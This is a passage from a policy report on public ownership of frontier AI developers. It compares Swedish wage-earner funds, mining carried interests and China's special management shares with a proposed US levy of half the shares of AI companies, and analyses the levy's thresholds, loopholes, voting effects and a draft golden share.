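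Union representatives held seven of the nine seats on each fund's board. The five funds could in theory have controlled large companies by combining their votes, at 8% each for a total of 40%, but they never did. They generally did not ask for seats on the boards of listed companies. When one fund tried to name a director at the clothing retailer H&M in 1990, the majority owner refused. A board member of another fund said the owner of the steelmaker Avesta had made sure the fund could not buy any shares when the company went public.

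At the end of 1991 the funds had SEK 20.1 billion in assets. Together they held 2.6% of the shares on the Stockholm exchange by value, making them the eighth-largest owner there. The head of one fund had already said that the fund more or less resembled a traditional investment company, and Meidner agreed.

### Why the Swedish plan failed

Swedish employers campaigned against the wage-earner funds from 1978, and much harder from 1982. Between September 1981 and August 1982, opposition in opinion polls rose from 38% to 57%, while support fell from 27% to 15%. On 4 October 1983, between 75,000 and 100,000 people marched against the funds in one of the largest demonstrations in Swedish history. But voters elected the Social Democrats in both 1982 and 1985, and both times ranked other issues well above the funds.

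Historians disagree about how much the campaign mattered. Westerberg argues that the employers' refusal to compromise pushed the Social Democrats to keep softening the proposal. Ikebe replies that party leaders had removed the radical parts before most of the campaign, and that union members who supported the original plan could not organize against their own leaders. The dates support Ikebe's account on the most important point, because Feldt's group published its plan for cash payments in February 1981, before the biggest protests. The employers' pressure better explains the later limits, such as the 8% cap.

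Carl Bildt's centre-right government took office in October 1991, and its first bill abolished the funds. The government moved their assets into research foundations and venture capital, partly so that a later Social Democratic government could not revive the funds. The assets came to about SEK 27 billion, including gains made while the government was selling the shares. Companies that had paid the profits tax got shares in two new investment firms, one of which, Bure, later invested heavily in private hospitals and schools.

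Under Meidner's original plan, the funds would have needed 35 years to own half of a typical company. Sweden held elections every three years at the time, so the plan would have had to survive 11 or 12 of them, and its opponents could have repealed it while the private owners were still in control. Sanders's approach has an advantage here, because a government that already owns half of a company is harder to remove as an owner. But a levy that takes half at once also gives its opponents more reason to fight it from the start.

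### Free carried interests in mining

Many governments get shares in every large mine in the country through a free carried interest, a fixed percentage of the mining project for which the state pays nothing. The other owners also cover, or "carry", the state's part of the cost of building the mine.

Suppose a company spends $1 billion on a mine in a country with a 10% free carried interest. The company covers the full cost and gets 90% of the shares in the local business that runs the mine, while the state gets the other 10% without paying. If that business later pays $100 million in dividends, the state receives $10 million. A free carried interest usually also protects the state from dilution, so it keeps its 10% when the company puts in more money.

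Ghana's Minerals and Mining Act of 2006 gives the state a free 10% of every operation with a right to mine. The act comes even closer to a sector-wide golden share by letting the minister require any mining company to issue the state a special share for no payment. Unless the two sides agree on other terms, the special share has no votes and no claim on dividends, but the company needs the holder's written consent to wind itself up or to sell its mining lease or a large part of its assets. The state can claim this share even from companies it never owned, unlike in Britain, which wrote its special shares into the articles of one company at a time.

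Mali's 2023 mining code goes further. According to South Centre (2025), it gives the state a free 10% of each project and an option to acquire another 20% during the first two years of commercial production, so the state could own up to 30% of a new mine.

State shares cover so much of the mining industry because nobody may mine legally without the state's permission. Chambers' *Mining 2026* explains that in Mali only the government can grant mining permits, and landowners do not own the minerals under their land. The state can attach its percentage to each permit, so a new company gives the state its shares when it enters the industry. A public owner that buys into AI developers one by one has to notice a promising newcomer and persuade it to sell, but a mining ministry can wait for the newcomer to apply. The main gap is illegal mining, such as the unlicensed gold digging that is widespread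 in Ghana, where the state gets no shares in it.

### Barrick in Mali

A dispute between Mali and the Canadian company Barrick tested how much power the permit gives the state. Barrick owns 80% of Loulo-Gounkoto, Mali's largest gold complex, and the state owns the other 20%. Afronomicslaw's *Barrick Mining Corporation v. Republic of Mali* traces the dispute to the 2023 code, which raised the state's share of mining revenue. Barrick had older agreements with the government and at first refused to adopt the new rules.

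Mali jailed four of Barrick's employees and issued an arrest warrant for its chief executive, Mark Bristow. Work at the complex stopped in January 2025, and in June a Malian court put it under temporary administration. Barrick had started arbitration at the World Bank's dispute tribunal, but it could not move the ore body to another country while it waited for a ruling. Its permit for Loulo, one of the two sites, was also due to expire in February 2026.

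Barrick and Mali settled in November 2025. Miningmx's *Barrick to pay Mali $430m as bows to mining code*, citing Bloomberg, reported that Barrick accepted the 2023 code and agreed to a settlement worth 244 billion CFA francs. It would pay 144 billion within six days of signing. Africanews' *Canadian firm Barrick settles gold mining dispute with Mali* (2025) explains that another 50 billion would come from tax credits Mali owed the company, and that Barrick had paid the remaining 50 billion a year earlier. Barrick also dropped its arbitration case.

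In return, Mali dropped its charges, agreed to release the employees and gave Barrick back operational control. In February 2026 the government approved a ten-year renewal of the Loulo permit. *Barrick Chief Meets Mali Prime Minister* (Mann, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a Barrick executive was still promising the prime minister that the company would respect the code.

Mali got its way on the rules and received money, but there is no sign that it gained more shares. Ecofin Agency's *Barrick's Mali Gold Complex Rebounds After Shutdown* (2026) still put the state's holding at 20% in August. Such laws seem easier to apply to new projects than to old ones, where the company can point to an earlier agreement.

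The dispute was expensive for Mali too. The complex had generated nearly $900 million in revenue in 2024, and according to Afronomicslaw it has historically contributed between 5% and 10% of the country's economic output. It produced about 190,000 ounces of gold in the first half of 2026, roughly half its 2024 rate. Mali could wait only because the gold would still be there afterwards. If a government shut down an AI developer for a year, the developer's models would probably become obsolete and its best researchers would probably leave.

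### China's 1% shares

The Chinese state has bought stakes of about 1% in units of several large internet companies, often through a fund linked to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. The term for these stakes in Chinese rules is "special management shares". A regulation on online news services that took effect in 2017 provided for them in companies that met certain conditions, but left the details for later.

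Weibo, a social media company similar to X, disclosed that a state-backed investor bought 1% of one of its subsidiaries in 2020, with the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors and to veto certain decisions about content and some future fundraising. In 2021 state investors paid 2 million yuan (about $300,000) for 1% of a Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and also got one of three board seats. Press reports said the government's director would have a say over business strategy, senior appointments and content on ByteDance's Chinese platforms. In January 2023 a state fund took 1% of a subsidiary of Alibaba, the online retail and cloud computing group, and named a director there.

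These shares are much cheaper than a stake in the whole group, because the state buys into only the subsidiary that matters. The ByteDance unit held licences the company needed for its Chinese apps. ByteDance could not easily escape the government's director by moving those apps to another subsidiary, because the new subsidiary would need licences from the same government. An American golden share in the subsidiary that released a developer's models would be much easier to avoid, since the parent could release its next model through another subsidiary.

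It is hard to tell how much the shares changed what the companies published, because the Chinese government censored online platforms long before it owned shares in any of them, and it also censors platforms in which it has no known stake. The state also continued to regulate companies after buying shares in them. In December 2021, about 20 months after the state investor bought into Weibo, the internet regulator fined the company 3 million yuan over its content and said that Weibo had already received 44 penalties that year. If the government's director had been able to stop the offending posts in advance, the regulator would have had less to punish. The shares probably give the state earlier information and an easy way to communicate its wishes, but the threat behind those wishes comes from its power as a regulator.

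State ownership of China's AI developers is also patchy. Alibaba's Qwen models come from its cloud business, which is separate from the subsidiary in which the state fund bought its 1%. In March 2025 investors owned by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested in Zhipu, a leading model developer that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. They bought ordinary stakes, much as private investors would, and cities that want AI jobs may have little interest in slowing a developer down. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, controlled the company in 2025 and funded it through his hedge fund.

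China oversees AI developers mainly by requiring permission. Since August 2023, developers whose AI services are available to the Chinese public and can influence opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms, whether or not the state owns any of their shares.

### What AI developers share with mines

State stakes could cover every mining company because each one needed a licence. American AI developers don't need a licence to train or sell a model, and the federal review of new models is voluntary. They also don't use up a resource that the state owns. Ghana can describe its free 10% stake as part of the price of its gold, but an AI developer buys its chips from Nvidia and hires its own researchers. Sanders's claim that AI companies owe the public for their training data may be fair, but it doesn't make the government the legal owner of that data.

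AI developers are a little more like mines in that they need huge fixed investments. A data centre costs billions of dollars and cannot leave the country, so a government could threaten to cut off its power, much as Mali stopped work at Loulo-Gounkoto. But many developers rent their computers, and a finished model is a file that they can copy to another country. Even a developer that stayed in the country would lose less by abandoning its chips after a few years than Barrick would by abandoning ore that could last another 16 years.

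Congress could require a licence to train or release the most powerful models. Each licence could give the state a free carried interest or a special share like Ghana's, and researchers who left to start a new company would need a licence too. But the government could also write safety rules directly into the licence. Mali's mining permits already include environmental and social requirements, as Chambers notes, and the state does not need its 10% stake in a mine to enforce them.

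## Which developers a law would reach and which would escape

American AI developers need no licence, so a law that claimed shares in all of them would have to define them clearly enough for the Treasury to know which companies owe it shares. Too broad a definition would give the state a half stake in companies that have never trained a model, while one that is too narrow may miss a developer whose early release makes it pointless to delay releases at all the others.

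### What a definition can measure

Most laws on advanced AI start with a threshold for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that chips perform while a developer trains a model. The threshold is usually 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations. Running without interruption, 10,000 chips that each perform a million billion operations a second would take about 12 days to reach 10²⁵ and nearly four months to reach 10²⁶. Before training starts, a developer knows roughly how much compute a model will need, so it can tell whether the law will apply.

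But compute is an imperfect guide to what a model can do. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) lists three developments that make it less reliable, which are more efficient training, distillation (training a small model on the answers of a larger one) and reinforcement learning (improving a model through trial and error). A developer that used all three well might come close to the frontier with a model below the threshold. A fixed threshold also covers more companies every year as computing gets cheaper. Only a handful of models now exceed 10²⁶ operations, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Most of those models will be well behind the frontier by then.

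Sales are much easier for a tax office to check, but they begin after the model is built. Safe Superintelligence, a lab co-founded in 2024 by a former OpenAI chief scientist, raised money at a $32 billion valuation the next year without having a product. A test based on sales would miss such a company for as long as investors kept funding it without any sales.

A law could count spending instead. New York's RAISE Act, as the governor first signed it, defined a large developer as a company that had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on training compute, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. Lawmakers planned to replace that test with a $500 million revenue threshold to match California's, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final law also adopted California's definition of covered models.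 Matching rules are convenient for companies that operate in both states, but the original spending test would suit a public owner better because it would cover a laboratory that lived on its investors' money.

The law also has to define which developers are *domestic*. Using place of incorporation would give a government the most power over a company's shares, because they exist under the law of the place where the company is incorporated. Congress can override a Delaware charter but not a British one. However, place of incorporation is also one of the easiest things for a company to change. Data centres, staff and customers are harder to move, but a law based on them would cover foreign companies, in which Congress has no power to create shares.

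### How the thresholds compare

Sanders's bill combines compute and receipts, as the state laws do, but with different numbers.

| Law | Training compute | Yearly revenue | Link to the place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders bill | At least 10²⁵ operations, for companies that develop, distribute or sell models | Over $200 million from AI business, counting affiliates | None in the definition |
| California, SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ | Over $500 million from any business, counting affiliates, for the full duties | None in the definition |
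| Illinois, SB 315 | Over 10²⁶ | Same as California | For the ownership filing, work on the model in Illinois, even in part |
| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵ | None | Placing the model on the EU market |

The last three require developers to provide things like safety plans and incident reports. Illinois also requires a yearly outside audit under a law that the governor signed on 6 July 2026 and that takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. A company covered by one of these laws by mistake has to do some unnecessary paperwork, whereas the owners of a company covered by a share levy by mistake would lose half the company.

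Crowell & Moring reads the state laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state, which includes practically every major developer in the world. A state can require a foreign company to file a safety report as a condition of doing business there, but it would be harder to make the company hand over half of its shares.

The revenue columns measure different things. In AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted text, the $500 million threshold covers all revenue of the developer and its affiliates. A laboratory owned by an advertising group can therefore count as large even if it has never sold any AI. Sanders's bill counts only receipts from AI business, so the same laboratory might owe nothing.

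California also has a lower tier for developers with less revenue. Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model above the compute line is a frontier developer and must report serious incidents. But only large developers must send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. A laboratory with no sales is exempt from that duty, even though it may use its models only internally.

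The European law has a useful safeguard for reaching small developers that unexpectedly catch up using little compute. *Article 51* lets the European Commission decide, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, that a model's capabilities are equivalent to those of models above the compute threshold. The Commission can also change the thresholds. In a share levy, however, the same power would let an administration choose which companies lost half their shares, and it could extract large concessions from a company just by threatening to designate it. In California, by contrast, a state department will review the definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes.

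Sanders's bill also has a safeguard, though a weaker one. Each year the Treasury, in coordination with the Commerce Department, would adjust the threshold of 10²⁵ operations to reflect better training methods. If a new method gave the same results with half the operations, the threshold would presumably fall to 5 × 10²⁴. This would stop developers from escaping the bill by training more efficiently. But the threshold would stay at a fixed level of ability while the frontier advanced, so the bill would cover more and more developers far behind the frontier.

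Illinois will also collect information that any public owner would want. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large privately held developers to tell the state who owns 5% or more of them. Listed developers must name only holders of 50% or more, so among the five American developers the 5% rule would apply only to OpenAI.

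### Who counts as an AI company under Sanders's bill

The U.S. Senate bill lists four kinds of AI business: data centres, computing infrastructure, AI services and advanced robotics. The 10²⁵ threshold applies only to AI services. A company that has never trained a model can still owe half of its AI business because it sells chips, servers or networking equipment to data centres.

The bill would reach a very broad range of companies. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) names Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX as likely to be covered, and R Street's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence*, a critique from a free-market think tank, adds IBM. R Street also describes the bill as a tax on gross receipts, but receipts only determine which companies owe shares. The robotics category covers machines that use AI to do commercial work even partly on their own, so a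 manufacturer of self-steering tractors could owe the public a 50% stake in that business. A laboratory would owe nothing until it sold something, even if it had trained the world's best model.

One reason to include chips and data centres is that a fund that owned half of them could influence developers it didn't own. But the bill justifies taking shares on the grounds that AI models draw on humanity's writing and art, which is a weak reason to take shares in a maker of network switches.

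Companies could not get under the $200 million threshold by splitting their sales among subsidiaries, because the bill adds together the receipts of companies under common control. But it applies this rule only to the threshold and doesn't specify which company in a group owes the shares. If a parent and its subsidiary both did AI business, each would seem to owe half its shares. The fund would then own 50% of the subsidiary directly and half of the parent's remaining 50%, or 75% in all. Sanders presumably doesn't intend this, and a sentence naming one taxpayer per group would fix it.

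The receipts test would be fairly easy to enforce, because the bill requires large business customers to report what they buy. A business that spends more than roughly $30 million a year on AI infrastructure, services or robots would have to tell the Treasury how much it paid and to whom. The Treasury could not use these reports to find a chatbot company whose subscribers are ten million households, but it would find most other sellers.

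The same reports would identify some developers that the definition misses. A laboratory that had no sales but bought $1 billion of its own chips would have to file a report, so the Treasury would know about it but have no claim on its shares. Congress could close this gap by making spending a trigger, as New York originally did. One Illinois General Assembly bill on AI liability shows how to draft such a trigger. It counts a model as a frontier model if it either used more than 10²⁶ operations or cost more than $100 million in compute.

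### Ten cases

The next table applies Sanders's bill and California's law, SB 53, to ten developers, assuming that each has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. "Full duties" are those of a large frontier developer under SB 53.

| Developer | Shares owed under Sanders's bill | Full duties in California |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Half | Yes |
| Anthropic | Half | Yes |
| Google's AI unit | Half, after Alphabet splits it off | Yes |
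| Meta | Half of its AI business, after a split | Yes |
| xAI, inside SpaceX | Half of the group's AI business, after a split | Yes |
| Well-funded laboratory with no sales | None | No, only the lighter duties |
| Nonprofit without shares | None | Only if revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Developer that uses its models only internally | Probably none | Only if its group's revenue exceeds $500 million |
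| New foreign company founded by departing staff | Half on paper once AI receipts exceed $200 million, but hard to collect | Only if revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Chinese developer selling in the US | Half on paper if AI receipts exceed $200 million, but hard to collect | Only if its group's revenue exceeds $500 million |

The bill would clearly cover the large commercial American developers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each had well over $200 million in AI-related revenue in 2025, The Center Square reported, and none of them could stay below the threshold without giving up most of its business. The developers the bill would miss are in the lower half of the table.

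Meta's case is less clear than its row suggests because Meta earns most of its money from advertising. If Meta uses a model to choose which advertisement to show, the bill doesn't make clear whether the advertiser's payment counts as a receipt from AI business. If it does count, the bill covers almost any large company that trains a big model for its own use. If it doesn't, what remained of Meta after the split could train a new model for its advertising system and owe nothing, as long as it didn't sell the model. Alphabet could do the same for its search engine.

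A developer that uses its models only internally raises the same question. Suppose a hedge fund trains a frontier model and earns $3 billion by trading on the model's predictions. The bill treats research as a business even when it brings in no income, so the fund has an AI business. But the fund's receipts come from trading shares, and it could plausibly argue that none of them come from AI. European law treats internal use more carefully. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the rules can apply to a model used only in internal processes if those processes are essential to a product the company provides to others, or if they affect the rights of people in the EU. These conditions still leave out a model that only helps its developer do research.

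A laboratory with no sales would come under the bill once it started selling, but perhaps too late. If it launched a product in January and took in $50 million a month, it would pass $200 million in May. The fund would have no say over the first four months of the release, and in the example of A, B and C, a rival's release after two months spoiled a six-month delay. If the laboratory gave its model away, it might never owe any shares. The bill also leaves unclear whether interest on savings counts as a receipt from AI business. A laboratory with $5 billion in the bank would earn $200 million a year at 4% interest.

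The bill's definition covers nonprofit corporations, but the levy is half of a company's stock, and a nonprofit has no stock. If a nonprofit owns an ordinary company, as the OpenAI Foundation does, the state could take shares in that company. A nonprofit that trained models itself would be out of reach of any law that works through shares. Raising tens of billions of dollars in donations would be difficult, so this gap is probably small, but a few very rich people could fund such a nonprofit at any time.

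Developers could also keep their shares but make them worth less by selling investors other claims on their revenue. The bill defines equity as stock, or as a partner's claim on capital or profits. If a corporation raised money by selling contracts that paid investors 30% of its revenue for 20 years, those investors would have much of the benefit of ownership without holding any stock. A tax court might treat such contracts as equity, but the bill would be stronger if it covered them expressly.

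### Splitting AI from everything else

The levy takes half of only the AI part of a company's business, so Google, Meta and SpaceX would first have to separate that part from the rest. The bill calls this structural separation and gives companies 90 days to do it. AT&T took two years to give up its local telephone companies after agreeing to do so in January 1982.

Separating Google's AI business from the rest of the company would be harder than breaking up AT&T, whose local telephone companies were easy to identify, because Google's models help run its search engine, office software and cloud services. Axios compares the task to distinguishing a company's online business from its offline business in 1998, a distinction that soon stopped making sense. R Street adds that separation would end the internal subsidies that pay for AI research. Sanders might answer that losing those subsidies is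 unavoidable if search advertising is to stay out of the levy.

The bill doesn't make clear whether a group that misses the separation deadline owes the tax. One clause delays the tax until the separation is complete. The next imposes it on the "separated entity" when the 90 days run out, even if the separation isn't complete, in which case there may be no such entity. A group that delayed could argue that nobody owed the tax yet. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce the separation, but the separation section sets no fine for being late. Making the whole group liable for the tax until it finished separating would remove the incentive to delay.

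The separation rules also apply to companies that do nothing but AI, and could drastically restrict who may own those companies' shares. An AI company must not be "held by any entity engaged in any business other than" AI. This is obviously meant to stop Alphabet from keeping its AI unit as a subsidiary, but the bill doesn't define "held", and the word could cover a shareholding of any size. In that case SoftBank, which has other businesses, could not own shares in OpenAI. Google could not own shares in Anthropic, and neither could an insurance company that had bought a few on the stock exchange.

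Funds that only invest might escape the law. In *Higgins v. Commissioner* (1941), the Supreme Court held that managing one's own investments is not carrying on a business for tax purposes, however large the portfolio. Corporate investors, which have been among the developers' main sources of money, would not have this defence.

It is also unclear how a developer would comply, because a listed company cannot normally choose its shareholders or make them sell. The Federal Trade Commission would probably read "held" to mean "controlled", which would make the clause workable. Congress could ensure this reading by adding the word "controlled".

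Two other separation rules cause similar problems. The first bars an AI company from sharing a director with any entity that isn't an AI company. Because competition law already restricts directors from serving on the boards of two competitors, an outside director of Anthropic could sit on almost no other board, not even a hospital's. Elon Musk could not be an officer of both xAI and a separate rocket company. Under the second rule, an AI company may not "provide credit" to any other kind of business, which, taken literally, might stop a developer from letting corporate customers pay at the end of the month.

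### Moving the legal home abroad

Phillip Magness, an economist at the Independent Institute, told The Center Square that the levy could push companies offshore because the technology industry is mobile. He offered no evidence specific to AI developers, but American companies have moved abroad for savings worth less than half of their shares.

American companies that moved their legal home abroad usually did so through an inversion, in which a company places itself under a foreign parent and leaves most of its operations where they were. In 2004 Congress made this much harder. If the old company's shareholders end up with at least 80% of the foreign parent, the tax code treats the parent as American. Companies responded by merging with foreign firms large enough to keep their shareholders below that threshold. Medtronic, a medical device maker, moved its legal home from Minnesota to Ireland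 in 2015 by buying Covidien. Its shareholders got about 70% of the combined company, and its managers stayed in Minnesota.

Tighter rules could still stop such deals. In April 2016 the drug company Pfizer abandoned a $160 billion merger with Ireland-based Allergan, two days after the Treasury issued regulations that removed much of the tax benefit. This history suggests that companies will move their legal home when the law lets them keep everything else in place, and that most will stay if it doesn't.

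Sanders's bill learns from Medtronic. It would treat a foreign company that acquires an American AI company as domestic if either of two conditions holds:

- The American company's former shareholders own more than 50% of the foreign company.
- The foreign company's managers are mainly in the United States, and so is at least 25% of the group's staff, payroll, assets or income.

Suppose an American developer worth $900 billion merged with a foreign company worth $300 billion. The developer's shareholders would own 75% of the combined company, which is below the present 80% limit but above the bill's 50%. To get under 50%, the developer would need a foreign partner worth more than itself. For Anthropic, that means a partner worth more than about $1.5 trillion, and very few foreign companies are worth that much. A foreign buyer would also need approval from the committee that reviewed Nippon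 Steel's offer.

The bill makes an exception for a group with substantial business in its new home country. The Treasury regulations it relies on define this as at least a quarter of the group's employees, payroll, assets and income. A developer could hire people and build data centres in Britain, but customers are the hardest part of a company to move. The regulations count income by where the customers are, and few American developers could get a quarter of their sales from British customers, so the test is hard to pass.

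Timing is a bigger weakness. The inversion clause covers acquisitions of companies that already meet the bill's definition, so a start-up with $150 million in AI receipts could move abroad before it qualified. Existing developers could move during the months of debate in Congress, or in the 90 days after that before the clause took effect. Sanders's bill has no retroactive date, whereas the tighter inversion rules Congress passed in October 2004 applied to companies that had moved after March 2003.

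Moving the legal home might not help if the levy applied to foreign companies anyway. The bill's definition covers "any corporation or partnership" and does not require the company to be American. On that reading, a Chinese developer with $200 million in AI sales would owe half its shares to the US Treasury, even if all its customers were in China. But a court would probably look for some connection with the United States. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders describes the target as the largest AI companies "in our country", and Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* presents the separation and inversion clauses as ways of capturing domestic activity. A clause that treats some foreign companies as domestic would also have little purpose if the levy already covered them all.

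Even if a Chinese developer had a connection to the United States, the Treasury would struggle to obtain its shares. Chinese law governs those shares, and Chinese courts would not enforce an American order to issue more of them. Washington could seize the company's American property or bar it from selling to Americans. Congress threatened to exclude TikTok in 2024 by requiring the app's Chinese owner to sell the American business or lose it. The app still ran for about a year after the deadline because President Trump kept postponing enforcement. Such a threat works best on a company that needs American customers. A developer that didn't need them would leave the American market, and its models would still exist.

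### People and models that leave

A developer's most valuable assets are easier to move than its legal home. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, take up two terabytes. A ten-gigabit connection could send them abroad in under half an hour. The government could forbid this through export controls, which it used against two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. But it would have to act before the transfer, and the developer could still do its next training run abroad.

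Training runs are harder to move because they need data centres. A developer that left could rent some abroad, but it would have to find enough chips and electricity, and chips for foreign data centres may need American export licences. If it kept renting in the United States, its landlord might be half-owned by the fund. The government therefore has leverage over a developer that moves, but most of that leverage comes from control of chips and power and would exist without any shares.

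A developer's staff could leave for a company that the law doesn't reach. California doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining or founding a competitor. If 50 researchers resigned from an American developer and started a company in Singapore, the inversion clause would not apply, because the new company would not have acquired the old one. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection and paid to license its models, but didn't buy the company. A foreign developer could do something similar with an American one, leaving the public fund with half of a company that had little left but an office lease and some old chips. The fund's directors could vote against the licence, but the fund would have no directors on the board before the levy took effect.

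Departing researchers would still need a lot of money, and some investors would be discouraged because the new company could lose access to American customers. But the levy would give founders a strong reason to start abroad, since a company that grew up in the United States would owe half its equity just as it became successful. A lower percentage would weaken this incentive, since few founders would move to Singapore to avoid giving up 5%.

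A public owner's shares in a developer give it no power over people who have already downloaded the developer's model weights. The bill reaches some companies that handle such models, because its definition of "AI services" includes distributing a model as well as developing one. An American cloud company that earned $300 million by running a Chinese developer's free model for customers would owe half its AI business. California's law, by contrast, defines a developer as whoever trained a model or began training it.

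Modified models are harder to classify. Suppose a start-up takes a released model that was trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and uses another 10²⁴ to remove its safeguards. California counts the original training run together with later changes, so the total exceeds the threshold and the start-up may have become a frontier developer, even though it used only 0.5 per cent as much compute as the original run. In the EU, the Commission says that companies that modify a model take on a provider's duties only in exceptional cases. Sanders's bill would count the modified model as an AI service but take nothing unless the start-up's AI receipts exceeded $200 million, and someone who posts such a model online for free has no receipts from it.

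## What the owner could decide about safety

Even if Congress closed these gaps and a public owner held shares in all five American frontier developers, the owner might be unable to delay a single model. Shareholders act mainly by voting, and in several of these companies a few people can outvote everyone else.

### Who has the votes now

Alphabet and Meta have dual-class shares, in which some shares, usually the founders', carry more votes than others. Fortune (2026) reports that founders' and insiders' shares in such companies typically carry 10 or even 20 votes each.

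SpaceX, which owns xAI, has the same structure. According to investingLive (2026), its May prospectus gave Class A shares one vote each and Class B shares ten. Elon Musk held 12.3% of Class A and 93.6% of Class B, for 85.1% of the votes in total. These figures imply that Class A made up slightly more than half of the shares but carried about a tenth of the votes. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended prospectus, adds that Musk elects a majority of the board through his Class B shares and the rest through his combined votes. Only Class B shareholders can remove him as chief executive, as chairman or from the board. Critics pointed out in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026) that he therefore cannot be removed unless he votes for it himself.

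Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes five classes of shares, two of which consist of a single share each and have no claim on profits.

- The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in the company, holds the Class T share. It elects four of the seven directors, as The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports.
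- A company belonging to the seven co-founders holds the Class F share, which has 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other three directors. Each founder gets one vote on how to use it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.
- Investors on the stock exchange hold Class A shares, which have the remaining 49.9%.
- Business partners mostly hold Class N shares, which normally have no votes.
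- Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which have votes on a few matters and no claim on profits.

Even if every Class A investor voted the same way, they could not elect a single director against the founders' wishes.

A new public shareholder in OpenAI would need to know the source of any right the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has to appoint directors. If the right came from a special class of shares, Sanders's levy would give the government half of that class, but the levy probably wouldn't affect a contractual right.

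### What 5% and 50% would change

A 5% holding would give the government almost no influence over any of the five developers. At Anthropic, 5% of Class A would have about 2.5% of the general votes and no say over the trust's four directors. At SpaceX, on the May figures, 5% of Class A would have had about 0.5% of the votes. The government would have even less influence if it agreed, as it did at Intel, to vote with the board on most matters.

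Sanders's bill would change much more, because it takes half of every class of shares, including the founders'. In a company with 80 ordinary shares that have one vote each and 20 founder's shares that have ten, the founder has 200 of the 280 votes, or 71%. The levy doubles the number of shares in both classes, so the fund gets 280 of the new total of 560 votes, and the founder's 200 votes fall to 36%. Because the levy halves everyone's percentage, no founder could keep a majority, however many votes each founder's share carried.

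The fund wouldn't have a majority either. If every private shareholder voted against it, the result would be a tie. Ties will be rare when a listed company elects directors, since some small investors don't vote. If a tenth of the ordinary private shares in the example went unused, the fund would win by 280 votes to 272. But under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, mergers and changes to the charter generally need a majority of all eligible votes, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. The fund could therefore block a merger or charter change, but would need some private support to pass one.

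At xAI the result would depend on how SpaceX split off the AI business. If the new company copied SpaceX's share classes, Musk's share of Class B would fall from 93.6% to 46.8%, and he would lose his power to choose most of the directors. The fund would hold 50% of the class and could probably remove him if even one other Class B holder agreed or failed to vote.

At Anthropic, the fund and the trust would each have one vote on four of the seven directors, because there is only one Class T share and the levy would create a second. If they disagreed, neither could elect or remove any of the four. Delaware directors stay in office until someone replaces them, so those the trust had already chosen could stay on for years, although a shareholder could ask a court to appoint a custodian. For the other three seats, the fund would have half of the founders' 50.1% and half of the investors' 49.9%,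 or exactly 50%. It would win those seats unless every private shareholder voted against it. The most likely result is a board with three directors from the fund and four from the trust.

The table compares the three kinds of holding, assuming that Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX have to split off their AI businesses before the levy takes half.

| Developer | 5% of the ordinary shares | 50% of every class | Golden share |
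|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet and Meta | Less than 5% of the votes | Half of the votes in the new AI company, and no founder majority | Veto, if the share binds the parent and all its subsidiaries |
| xAI (SpaceX) | About 0.5% of the votes | Half of the votes, and Musk loses his majority | The same, under Texas company law |
| OpenAI | A small minority, with little say over the board | Half of the shares, but perhaps not half of the foundation's powers | Veto, whatever the foundation wants |
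| Anthropic | About 2.5% of general votes | A tie with the trust over four directors, and probable control of the other three | Veto, even if the trust and the founders disagree |

A levy of 50% plus one share of each class would avoid tied votes. British ministers took the same precaution in 1982, when they gave Britoil's special share one more vote than all other shares combined.

Managers decide when to release a model, so if the directors deadlock over delaying it for safety, the release goes ahead. Under a golden share, the company may not release the model until the holder agrees.

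### A model golden share

Anthropic already has two special shares without a claim on profits, so a third would be a modest addition to its charter. To add one by agreement, the board, where the trust's directors have a majority, would have to consent, and then the founders, through their 50.1%. SpaceX is a Texas corporation, according to its *Form S-1* (2026), so a lawyer would have to adapt the text to Texas law.

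A golden share written for a frontier developer might read like this.

1. The public owner holds one special share. It pays no dividend, has no ordinary votes, and the holder cannot sell it.
2. The company, and every business it controls, must obtain the holder's written consent before it does any of the following:
   - gives anyone else a copy of the weights of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, except a data centre that runs the model for the company under agreed security rules;
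   - moves its legal home, its headquarters or its main research abroad, or sells the business that trains its models;
   - removes or relaxes a commitment in its published safety policy, or makes an exception to one;
   - starts training that would bring a model's total above 10²⁷ operations.
3. The company must ask at least 60 days in advance and supply its safety test results. If the holder doesn't reply in time, it has refused consent to a release of weights or a move abroad, and has given consent to anything else.
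4. The company reports every month how much computing power each large project has used. The holder may send an observer to the board's safety committee, and employees may contact the holder directly.
5. If the company breaks clause 2, the special share gains enough votes to appoint and remove all the directors until the company has put the matter right.

Under clause 3, the effect of an official's silence depends on whether the company can undo the decision. The company shouldn't have to wait indefinitely for a slow official before starting a training run or changing a safety policy, because it can stop the run halfway or restore the policy. It should wait for an answer before releasing weights, because it cannot recall them once other people have copied them.

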